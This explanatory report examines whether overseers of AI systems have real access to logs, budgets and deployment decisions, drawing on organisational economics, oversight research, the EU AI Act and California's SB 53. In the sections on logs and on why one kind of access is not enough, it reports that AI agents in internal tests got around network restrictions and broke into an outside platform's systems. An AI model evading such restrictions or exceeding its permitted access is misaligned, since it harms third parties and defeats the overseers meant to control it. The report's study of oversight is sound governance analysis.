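# Do the Human Overseers of AI Systems Have Real Access to Logs, Budgets and Deployment Decisions?

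## Who oversees AI systems, and what access they need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which an organisation must assign someone to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. An overseer is a person or body formally charged with supervising an AI system or its developer, with some power to question, correct or stop it.

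The charge gives an overseer formal authority, the right to decide as stated in a law, charter or contract. Real authority is actual control over what happens, and it depends on who holds the information. An organisation's administrators, usually its executives and the people who report to them, control its staff, money, computer systems and agenda from day to day. An overseer who needs records, analysts or advance notice of a launch normally has to get them from the administrators. The administrators can therefore leave the overseer with the title but without the information, resources or advance notice the role depends on. A tight budget or a vendor's standard contract can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

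*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person who supervises an AI system is effective only under four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that changes the system or its effects; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action; self-control, which fatigue or boredom can take away; and fitting intentions, meaning the wish to prevent the harm. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an action that the workplace disregards by default, do not count as causal power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions to institutions and adds one about timing. Control means detecting a serious problem, challenging the decision and stopping the action while a stop can still change the outcome. By the same reasoning,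 overseers have effective access if they can obtain and use logs, money and staff, and have a say in deployment, early enough to matter and without the consent of the people they oversee.

### Five kinds of overseer

The overseer closest to an AI system is the person who supervises it in daily use, such as a radiologist who checks an AI-generated report on a scan. This person works for the organisation that uses the system and checks its outputs, often one at a time. The EU's AI Act requires this sort of human oversight for high-risk systems. The work is hard even when the overseer can see everything that needs checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants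 often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clear account of their responsibilities and some insight into how the system had reached its marks.

An internal safety committee consists of employees who review the risks of AI systems their colleagues build. Such committees matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In an early beta version of its framework, OpenAI committed to creating a Safety Advisory Group.

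A company's board oversees its AI systems only through its executives. The company pays any directors who receive a fee. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of dependence in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories and boards on executives, and at each link the people doing the work may know more than those who rely on them. Some boards have a specialised oversight body. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can require safety measures, including halting a release.

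Outside assessors test a developer's models or examine its practices without being on its staff. Most are small nonprofits, and who should fund them is unsettled, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic, another frontier developer, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for an embedded assessment and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all developers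 pay into an independently managed common fund, so that no company pays its own assessors.

Public authorities, funded by taxes or an industry levy, oversee companies on behalf of the public. They range from technical bodies that only test and report to regulators that can compel companies to act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it judges the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Bank supervision is the usual comparison for what a public authority can become. Bank supervisors' powers range from sending a warning letter to withdrawing a bank's licence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that supervisors use the milder powers all the time because everybody knows the harsher ones exist.

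### Logs

A log is a stored record of what an AI system received, produced and did, and of who changed or approved the system. A bank's chatbot log would include customers' questions, the chatbot's answers, the time and the model version. A frontier developer keeps far larger records, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training data, test transcripts and alerts from monitoring software.

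Records of who approved what are easy to overlook. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would name those who supplied the evidence, challenged the decision and made it, and note whether anyone could still undo it. Companies guard information about these human decisions more closely than technical information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would carry out embedded assessments. The resources on offer included checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that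 nobody would have access to the company's internal Slack, its staff messaging tool. The assessors can therefore learn more about what the models did than about what staff thought of it at the time.

Who holds an AI system's logs matters as much as what the logs contain. When a hospital or bank buys an AI system as an online service, the logs are often on the vendor's servers. When a developer uses its own model, its own engineers keep the logs. The overseer does not hold them in either case. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring degrades when relevant signals are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Whoever holds the logs can cause any of these problems without altering any entries.

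### Budgets

An overseer's budget consists of money, staff and compute. Money pays for outside experts and for the overseer's own post, so whoever controls it has power over the overseer. NASA requires a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software that astronauts' lives depend on. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI.

The number of staff reading the records, and the time they have, limit what an overseer can find, even if the access agreement allows more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger arrangements so far, a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That team has to cover training, testing and internal use.

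The compute budget is the share of an organisation's processors and processor time that a team may use. It matters because answering many questions about a model requires running it many times or retraining it, not just reading documents. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results because, it explained, few organisations beyond the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure for such work. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but overseers without compute can only comment on experiments that others run.

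### Deployment decisions

A deployment decision is the decision to put a model or system into use. An overseer can have a say in it through advice, consultation, approval or veto, and organisations' own descriptions tend not to distinguish these clearly. The decision-maker is free to ignore advice. Consultation means the decision-maker must ask for the overseer's opinion first, but can still ignore it. If the overseer's approval is required, deployment can't go ahead until they agree, whereas a veto allows it to go ahead unless they object.

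Requiring an overseer's approval differs from giving them a veto when nobody tells them about a launch. If their approval is required, they can hold up the launch by doing nothing. A veto works only if the overseer learns of the launch in time to object, so administrators can defeat it by staying quiet. Rocket launches require approval from every station, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Outsiders at most AI laboratories have neither power. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that these outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

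Deployment can be public or internal. A public release makes a model available to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff there already use the system to write code or run experiments, often under looser rules than the public version. They may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may give it access to company code or let it start training runs. Internal use produces none of the signals that outsiders can follow after a public release, such as user complaints, press reports and independent tests. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates of a public product, so an overseer may have no single point at which to refuse approval.

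Overseers who control only public release may act too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before the final tests that outsiders used to perform. Whether an existing rule covers internal deployment depends on its wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, examined how "deploy" is used and found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release.

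### Why one kind of access is not enough

An overseer who can veto a deployment but cannot see the logs lacks the information to use the veto well. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress that would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Regulators would already have to know which company to investigate before they could use that power. They would have no reason to look into a system used only inside a company, because they could get the relevant information only by making a request.

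Logs go unread without enough staff to read them, even inside the company that keeps them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Three outside researchers then investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The researchers acknowledged in their report that there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they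 rated well below that of human researchers. More people and more days might have solved this problem, but more permission would not have.

An overseer's finding changes nothing by itself if the overseer has no say in deployment. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, acknowledges that evaluations may not amount to much if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Publishing a finding can still bring pressure from customers, courts or legislators, but usually only after the system is in use. Even overseers with full powers may not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had strong powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, yet never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

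### A five-question test

These points reduce to five questions that one can put to any oversight role, from a ward supervisor to a national regulator.

1. Can the overseer get the record without asking permission?
2. Can the overseer hire someone to read it?
3. Does the overseer learn of the decision before anyone makes it?
4. Can the overseer stop it?
5. Does the overseer keep the job afterwards?

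A "no" to the first question doesn't prove bad faith. Companies have trade secrets to protect and security risks to manage, and OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the pre-approved list. But OpenAI can refuse, so oversight on those terms depends on the goodwill of the people being overseen. The fifth question also covers employees whose help an overseer needs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three staff members. Two of them said publicly that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI cited breaches of its rules on sensitive information and, CNBC reports, disputed their account. Whichever account is right, employees with something to tell an assessor now have a new risk to consider.

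In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system that ranks waiting patients by urgency. A clinical safety officer oversees it, and hospital policy allows her to suspend it at any time. The vendor runs the system on its own servers and keeps the logs there. One week, three nurses tell her that elderly patients who arrive confused seem to wait too long.

The overseer needs the system's scores for those patients. The vendor's contract entitles the hospital only to a monthly summary of accuracy. For anything more, she must file a request, which the vendor has 30 days to answer and reason to answer slowly. Suppose 9,000 rows of data eventually arrive. She has no budget, and the hospital's only data analyst works for the operations director, who bought the system and decides each spring whether to renew the overseer's contract. The data show that the vendor changed the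 model three weeks before the nurses spoke up and announced the change afterwards. She has the right to suspend the system, but the department gave up two triage nurses when it was installed and can no longer rank patients by hand at night, so that right has become what Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option.

The policy document would satisfy most readers, but the officer fails all five questions. Ordinary measures would change the answers. The vendor could copy each log entry to the hospital's own storage as the system writes it, and give two weeks' notice of updates. The hospital could fund a fixed number of analyst days, rehearse a night without the system, and let only the board end the officer's contract. However, copies of patient records bring privacy duties, a notice period delays updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce them, and standby nurses need wages.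 Copying the logs is the cheapest measure, but on its own it would help little, since the officer would have 9,000 rows and nobody to read them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether real overseers do better than the invented officer. Theory can explain why a right to decide loses its force when someone else holds the information, but not how often this happens. Laws and company charters establish what an overseer may demand on paper. Evidence of what happened behind a particular decision has to come from testimony and company records, which mostly come from people with a stake in the story. Assessors' contracts set the terms of access but leave open how a company applies them. Case studies of review bodies in government, health care and social media can follow an overseer over years, but they are too few to show how common a problem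 is. Surveys and audits can show that, though mainly for offices older than the AI industry. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as who pays the auditor, but only in an artificial setting. Research on log forensics and engineering helps answer the first question of the test, since it establishes what an overseer could recover from a record and who could have altered it beforehand.

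## Theory: why formal authority fails without information and money

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how a person with the right to decide can lose control to someone who knows more. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. The paper's examples include a board and its managers, and a thesis adviser and a student. In AI oversight, the overseer is the principal and the administrators are the agent. The "project" might be a release date, a test plan or the use of a new AI model inside the company.

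### The model, step by step

The overseer and the administrators face several possible projects that look identical at the start. They can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both. Some of the projects are bad enough that both sides would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

Each side then puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The overseer learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, while the administrators learn everything with probability e. The functions g_P(E) and g_A(e) measure the burden of this effort on the overseer and the administrators, which rises faster as each side gets closer to certainty.

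Three outcomes are possible:

- The overseer knows the facts. She chooses her favourite project, which is worth B to her, whatever the administrators recommend. They get βb on average.
- Only the administrators know the facts. They recommend their own favourite, which is worth b to them, and she accepts it. She gets αB on average.
- Nobody knows the facts, and nothing happens.

The numbers α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how well each side's favourite suits the other. If α is 1, the administrators' favourite is as good for the overseer as her own. When only the administrators know the facts, they have real authority, even though she keeps the right to overrule them.

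The overseer's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E), and the administrators' is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e). Each side raises its effort until a little more certainty would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two first-order conditions:

(1 − αe)B = g_P'(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A'(e)

The right-hand sides are marginal costs, meaning the cost of slightly more certainty. The overseer checks less when the administrators are well informed (high e) and their preferences are close to hers (high α), because their recommendation is then a fair substitute for her own research. The administrators investigate more when she knows little (low E), because their findings affect the decision only if she has none of her own.

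For example, let B = b = 1, α = 0.5, g_A = e²/2 and g_P = cE²/2, where c measures how hard it is for the overseer to learn anything. c is low if she has analysts, processor time and her own copy of the logs, and high if she has to ask for each of them. The conditions become 1 − 0.5e = cE and 1 − E = e, so E = 0.5/(c − 0.5).

| | Cheap information (c = 1.5) | Expensive information (c = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
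| Overseer learns the facts (E) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Administrators learn the facts (e) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Overseer's choice prevails (E) | 50% | 10% |
| Administrators' choice prevails, (1 − E)e | 25% | 81% |
| Nothing happens, (1 − E)(1 − e) | 25% | 9% |

The overseer has the same right to overrule in both columns. (Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is infinitely expensive, which these cost functions do not respect, but both solutions fall well short of certainty, so it makes no difference here.)

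A heavier workload has much the same effect as information that is hard to obtain. If an overseer with c = 1.5 has to review four such projects instead of one, and the cost depends on her total effort, E falls to about 0.09 and the administrators' choice prevails in 83% of cases. Trust has a similar effect. With one project and c still at 1.5, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the administrators' share from 25% to 69%, because an overseer who shares their outlook sees little reason to check.

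Administrators may also hold facts that would make the overseer's own research cheaper. In the model, they gain from sharing these facts only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.5, they neither gain nor lose from a small disclosure in the first column, where e is also 0.5. In the second column, e is 0.9, so they do better to withhold the facts. An overseer who is short of money can therefore also get less cooperation from administrators.

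### Is an ignorant overseer bad for anyone?

In the example, the overseer's payoff, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises from about 0.44 to 0.48 when information becomes harder to get. She saves effort, and the administrators do more research because they no longer expect her to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that, in general, this change can raise or lower her payoff. They also show that the best organisation in their model always overloads its superiors to some extent, as a way of promising subordinates that their initiative will be worthwhile. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to people who control AI systems and points to a trade-off between giving them the information they need to oversee a system and limiting the effect of that information on its performance.

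A company could use this argument to defend a thinly staffed safety committee. The defence works only if the administrators' favourite project is tolerable for everyone else. In the example, the overseer values that project half as much as her own favourite, so it is disappointing but harmless.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their model from monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and more checking always improves behaviour. Overseeing AI involves both situations. Checking whether an engineer deleted a log entry to hide a failure is monitoring, because everyone knows that is wrong. Whether a new model is ready for release is an open question, and an overseer who second-guesses every answer may discourage people from looking for good ones.

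The model may also understate the overseer's difficulties, because its principal hires the agent and writes the contract, whereas many AI overseers depend on the administrators for their own jobs. Economists have since tested the model in laboratory experiments with volunteers, but these can't easily reproduce that dependence.

### "No evidence, no release"

The main result depends on an uninformed overseer approving what the administrators recommend. She approves because Aghion and Tirole assume that a recommended project, though it may suit the administrators better than her, still brings her more on average than doing nothing. That assumption is reasonable for many business decisions but poor for an AI system that could cause serious harm.

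They consider the alternative in a footnote. Suppose one of the plausible projects would cause the overseer a loss, and the administrators have "hard" information, which she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until they show her that their proposal isn't the harmful one. Applied to AI, this becomes a rule of "no evidence, no release". The administrators, who could profit from her ignorance under the original arrangement, now have a reason to inform her because they can't release the system until they do.

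Even when the rule works, it keeps out only harmful projects, not those that are merely convenient for the administrators. An overseer for whom information is hard to get might still follow the administrators' recommendation most of the time, though she would no longer approve something dangerous by default.

She must also be able to refuse without losing too much herself. Suppose she would gain 1 from nine out of ten unexamined releases and lose 20 from the tenth. Approving an unexamined release then brings her 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, so she does better to refuse as long as she would lose less than 1.1 by waiting. If she would lose 3 by waiting, perhaps because the delayed product funds her department, she does better to approve. Administrators who know this don't need to produce evidence, so the rule has no effect.

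In another version of the model, the overseer starts to investigate when a proposal arrives, earns nothing meanwhile, and knows when the product will become obsolete. Waiting loses a larger share of the income from a short-lived product, so she investigates it less thoroughly. If α = 0.5, she has a steady 10% chance per week of learning the facts, and she doesn't discount future income, then by Aghion and Tirole's formula she would investigate a product with a 52-week life for up to 42 weeks. She would approve one with a life of ten weeks or less without investigating. AI companies replace their models quickly, so this result is discouraging for anyone who reviews them.

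An overseer can bear delay more easily when its funding doesn't depend on the launch, its term of office outlasts a refusal, or a fallback keeps the service running in the meantime. Repeated dealings may also help. Aghion and Tirole describe a patient superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and by the same logic an overseer's refusals should be more credible after it has refused a few releases. However, an overseer who loses nothing from delay may refuse too often, holding back useful systems as well as dangerous ones. The rule also works badly where nobody yet knows how to produce good evidence of safety, because it then amounts to a ban.

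The model also assumes that checking hard information is free. Checking evidence about an AI system takes staff and processors, and an overseer without them can't tell whether a long safety case is sound. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats a person's approval as substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality. Another problem is that the administrators choose the evidence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites an argument from the economics of advocacy that people who argue for a side supply selective information, and that an opponent with the right to appeal keeps them in check. An overseer could apply this by paying someone to argue against each release.

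### Expertise and secrecy

Aghion and Tirole trace their approach to Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist. Weber noticed that officials control much of what the state does, even though they own none of the offices and equipment they use, because they know the files and procedures much better than the ruler they serve. He cites Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom failed because officials dismissed them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

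Weber accepted that some secrecy serves a purpose, for example in diplomacy and war, but he thought officials extend it much further because it gives them power. They resist a parliament's efforts to learn anything through its own experts or from interest groups, and they prefer it to be badly informed. An AI company's trade secrets pose a similar problem, because an overseer usually has to see the material to judge whether there is good reason to withhold it.

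Weber argued that more formal power doesn't free a ruler from depending on officials for information. He thought an absolute monarch was more helpless before his officials than a constitutional king, because the monarch had no other source of information, while the king could also learn from public criticism. To reduce this dependence, other rulers set experts against each other in councils and demanded written submissions. Weber expected public authorities to have an even harder time with private business, since companies know their own trade better than any official and keep their secrets more safely. His evidence is historical examples, mostly from monarchies, which make the tendency plausible but don't show how common it is.

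AI may change who benefits from the gap between formal rights and actual control. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents have no interest of their own in gathering authority, so the benefit shifts to the people who design and configure them. The claim about agents is debatable, given that OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions in 2026. But even if it is wrong, when an overseer relies on an AI agent to summarise the logs, whoever sets the agent's instructions influences what she learns.

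### When the overseer has the facts and still fails

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal always acts on what she knows. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues allow for the fact that people sometimes don't. Epistemic access corresponds roughly to E in the model, and causal power to a right to overrule that works in practice. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart, because the principal is assumed to have them.

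An overseer can lose these for ordinary reasons. A hiring manager who is also supposed to check a hiring system for fairness has a conflict of roles if a fairer shortlist means interviewing candidates who look weaker. Having to explain her decisions can make an overseer more careful, but if every override requires a written report, she may let doubtful outputs through. Time pressure reduces epistemic access, and in extreme cases causal power too, since no one can use an override that is available for only a fraction of a second.

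Sterz and colleagues hold that three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) also together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, an overseer without access to the logs isn't responsible for missing what was in them, regardless of her job description. All four conditions are matters of degree, so how much access is enough depends on the system and the risk.

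### Does human oversight make matters worse?

Green (2021) gives the most sceptical account in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

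Green argues that research gives little support to any of these approaches. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it they often make the result worse. Police officers in London who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations don't reliably help, and they can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

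Green's second argument is that nominal oversight serves the organisation, because a human in the process makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and provides someone to blame when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they had decided to use it.

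Green wants to replace this with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can supervise it, and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. His model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

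Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught errors by automated systems, and better design can help. For instance, accuracy has improved on some tasks when a system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one and a person chooses from it. Gaube and colleagues would have one person check individual outputs, others look for patterns over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. They agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

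Green accepts that oversight can be improved somewhat, for example by having people form a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's. He objects that better oversight would also make it harder to oppose systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate, such as police facial recognition. That objection will persuade only those who think a system shouldn't exist. For other systems, whether people can supervise them is an empirical question, and Green treats it as one in his own proposal.

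Green's findings concern people who judge individual outputs, so they don't show that boards, assessors or regulators fail in the same way. The argument about false reassurance applies more directly to these bodies, because a safety committee may reassure customers and legislators whether or not it can read the logs. One weakness of Green's remedy is that the agency that wants the algorithm writes the report. A city council without analysts is then in the position of the uninformed principal in the Aghion–Tirole model.

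### Seven ways to hollow out a role

The theory suggests at least seven ways administrators can weaken an overseer without changing her charter, and each leaves traces an outsider could look for. These traces don't prove intent, so it helps to compare how the administrators treat the overseer with how they treat other teams.

1. Filtered information. Administrators pass on summaries instead of records, or present a single option with the trade-offs already worked out. *Behavioural feasible set* observes that whoever sets the menu of options can gain real authority while managers keep the final signature. One would observe reports written by the people under review, questions that must go through one contact, and bad news that reaches the overseer from the press.

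2. Late notice. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who become involved only when the annual report arrives and then have little choice but to approve it. Administrators with a proposal that the overseer would dislike can gain by submitting it late. After a launch, reversal has its own cost, so an overseer will stop only the worst cases. The evidence is in the dates: when the papers arrived, when the decision was due, and whether the company had already announced the launch.

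3. A starved budget. The overseer keeps her powers but can't pay for the work they require. One would look for a growing backlog, refused requests for experts or processor time, and a caseload that rises faster than the staff. A cut that affects every department equally is weaker evidence than one that falls on the overseer alone.

4. Narrowed scope. Administrators define the overseer's subject so that the important decisions fall outside it. Green shows how easily this happens with laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions, since a nominal human reviewer can be enough to avoid them. The signs are new definitions, systems reclassified as pilots or internal tools, and a falling share of major decisions that come before the overseer.

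5. Control of appointment and removal. Weber thought that a ruler's power over officials came partly from the queue of people who wanted their jobs, and that only officials with independent means could afford to defy him. Administrators can also choose an overseer who already agrees with them, which in the model means a high α and little checking. One would observe short renewable terms, posts left vacant, and departures soon after a refusal.

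6. Decisions routed around the overseer. A company may use an emergency procedure, an informal chat or a second committee with friendlier members. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent with several superiors may be able to play them off against each other, although superiors who disagree may also investigate more and veto more. The trace is a launch with no matching request for approval, or an approval dated after the launch.

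7. Control of publication. Administrators decide what the overseer publishes and when. This closes off the outside criticism that made Weber's constitutional king better informed than the absolute monarch. One would compare the draft with the published report and measure the time between them, and also check whether the overseer's contract lets her say that something is missing.

The number of refusals is an unreliable measure of an overseer's power, because an overseer who has never refused a release may be powerless or so formidable that nobody submits a weak proposal. Aghion and Tirole warn of this problem, since people hold back projects they expect a superior to reject. They suggest examining whose interests past decisions served and whose favour people in the organisation seek. At an AI company, that could mean asking whom the engineers try to win over before a launch.

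## What laws and company charters grant on paper

Laws, company charters and published policies show which rights an overseer has, the limits of those rights and who can go to court over them, but not whether anybody uses them. For example, a committee may be entitled to see every file but never ask for one.

### The supervisor of a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for the person who supervises an AI system in daily use. The rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and divide the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

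Article 12 of the EU AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for the logs it controls, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, lists what Article 14 requires the provider's design to let a supervisor do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting automated output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. On the paper's reading, a human must be able to override the system, not just be present. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the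 necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles come close to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, especially epistemic access and causal power.

The four articles give the supervisor little that she can insist on, because they place all the duties on the provider and the deployer. In the invented hospital example, the triage system's logs sit on the vendor's servers, so the hospital's duty to keep logs doesn't apply. The vendor must keep them, but none of the articles requires it to give them to the hospital. "Support" is the only word in Article 26 that might cover an analyst's time, and that article's next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The hospital must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk, but this duty falls on the hospital, so the officer has to convince whoever decides on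 its behalf.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, finds a wider gap. Providers must either build oversight measures into a system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to do so. The duty to monitor amounts to watching the system and suspending it when a risk appears. Article 26 could be read more strictly, because it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and its clause on resources mentions "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that legislators expected deployers to implement them. Courts can't settle the point until the duties apply.

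The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these four articles without changing their wording. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, attributes the main delay to technical standards that were not ready.

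A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Cooley adds that a vendor may keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems of this kind that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A hospital or a job centre could therefore work for years with a system that none of these rules cover.

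The Omnibus also softened a more general duty. From February 2025, providers and deployers were required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Article 26 requires a stricter standard of competence for supervisors, but that requirement also has the later start date.

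According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything determines whether the human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. Liability law offers some help after an injury. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but EU countries must adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The revised directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An injured patient could use these provisions, but a safety officer trying to prevent the injury could not. A hospital's lawyers might still cite the liability risk when they negotiate access to the logs.

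### An authority that can enter the building

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger rights to records. Through the Omnibus, the European Union made it solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, most law enforcement uses and AI in regulated products.

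The Office can demand information and order a company to explain its systems and provide access to them. It can also order the company to keep data, since logs may otherwise be deleted before anyone knows they are important. During an inspection, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first, but the judge cannot review whether the inspection is needed.

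These powers partly solve the problem that Kwon and Casper found in a US bill, where regulators need information to know whom to ask for more. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It still needs some reason to look, and it can enter premises only within the EU. If a developer's training and staff are in California, the Office would have to question it remotely or use its power to order access.

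The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal EU budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee a particular sum. The Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, and it can recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement from companies that don't comply. Fines go to the general EU budget, not to the Office.

The Office can restrict a system or withdraw it from the market, usually after release. For high-risk systems within its remit that need an independent assessment before sale, the Office is also responsible for the tests, which the provider pays for. If a company delays answering questions or admitting inspectors, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day.

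General-purpose models have their own rules. Companies whose models pose the greatest risks can show that they comply by signing the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories undertake to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking serious risks at every level of the organisation, and to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment is unusually direct about budgets, though management decides how much is "appropriate". The AI Office can now question that decision. Its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley.

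### California's law on published promises

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment as well as public release. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

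Because the company writes the commitments that the state will hold it to, it has an incentive to keep them vague. A promise that the safety committee "may" review a model, for example, is almost impossible to break. The law does discourage some exaggeration, since a company that advertises a powerful committee could face penalties for ignoring it.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries give the state much less detail than logs would.

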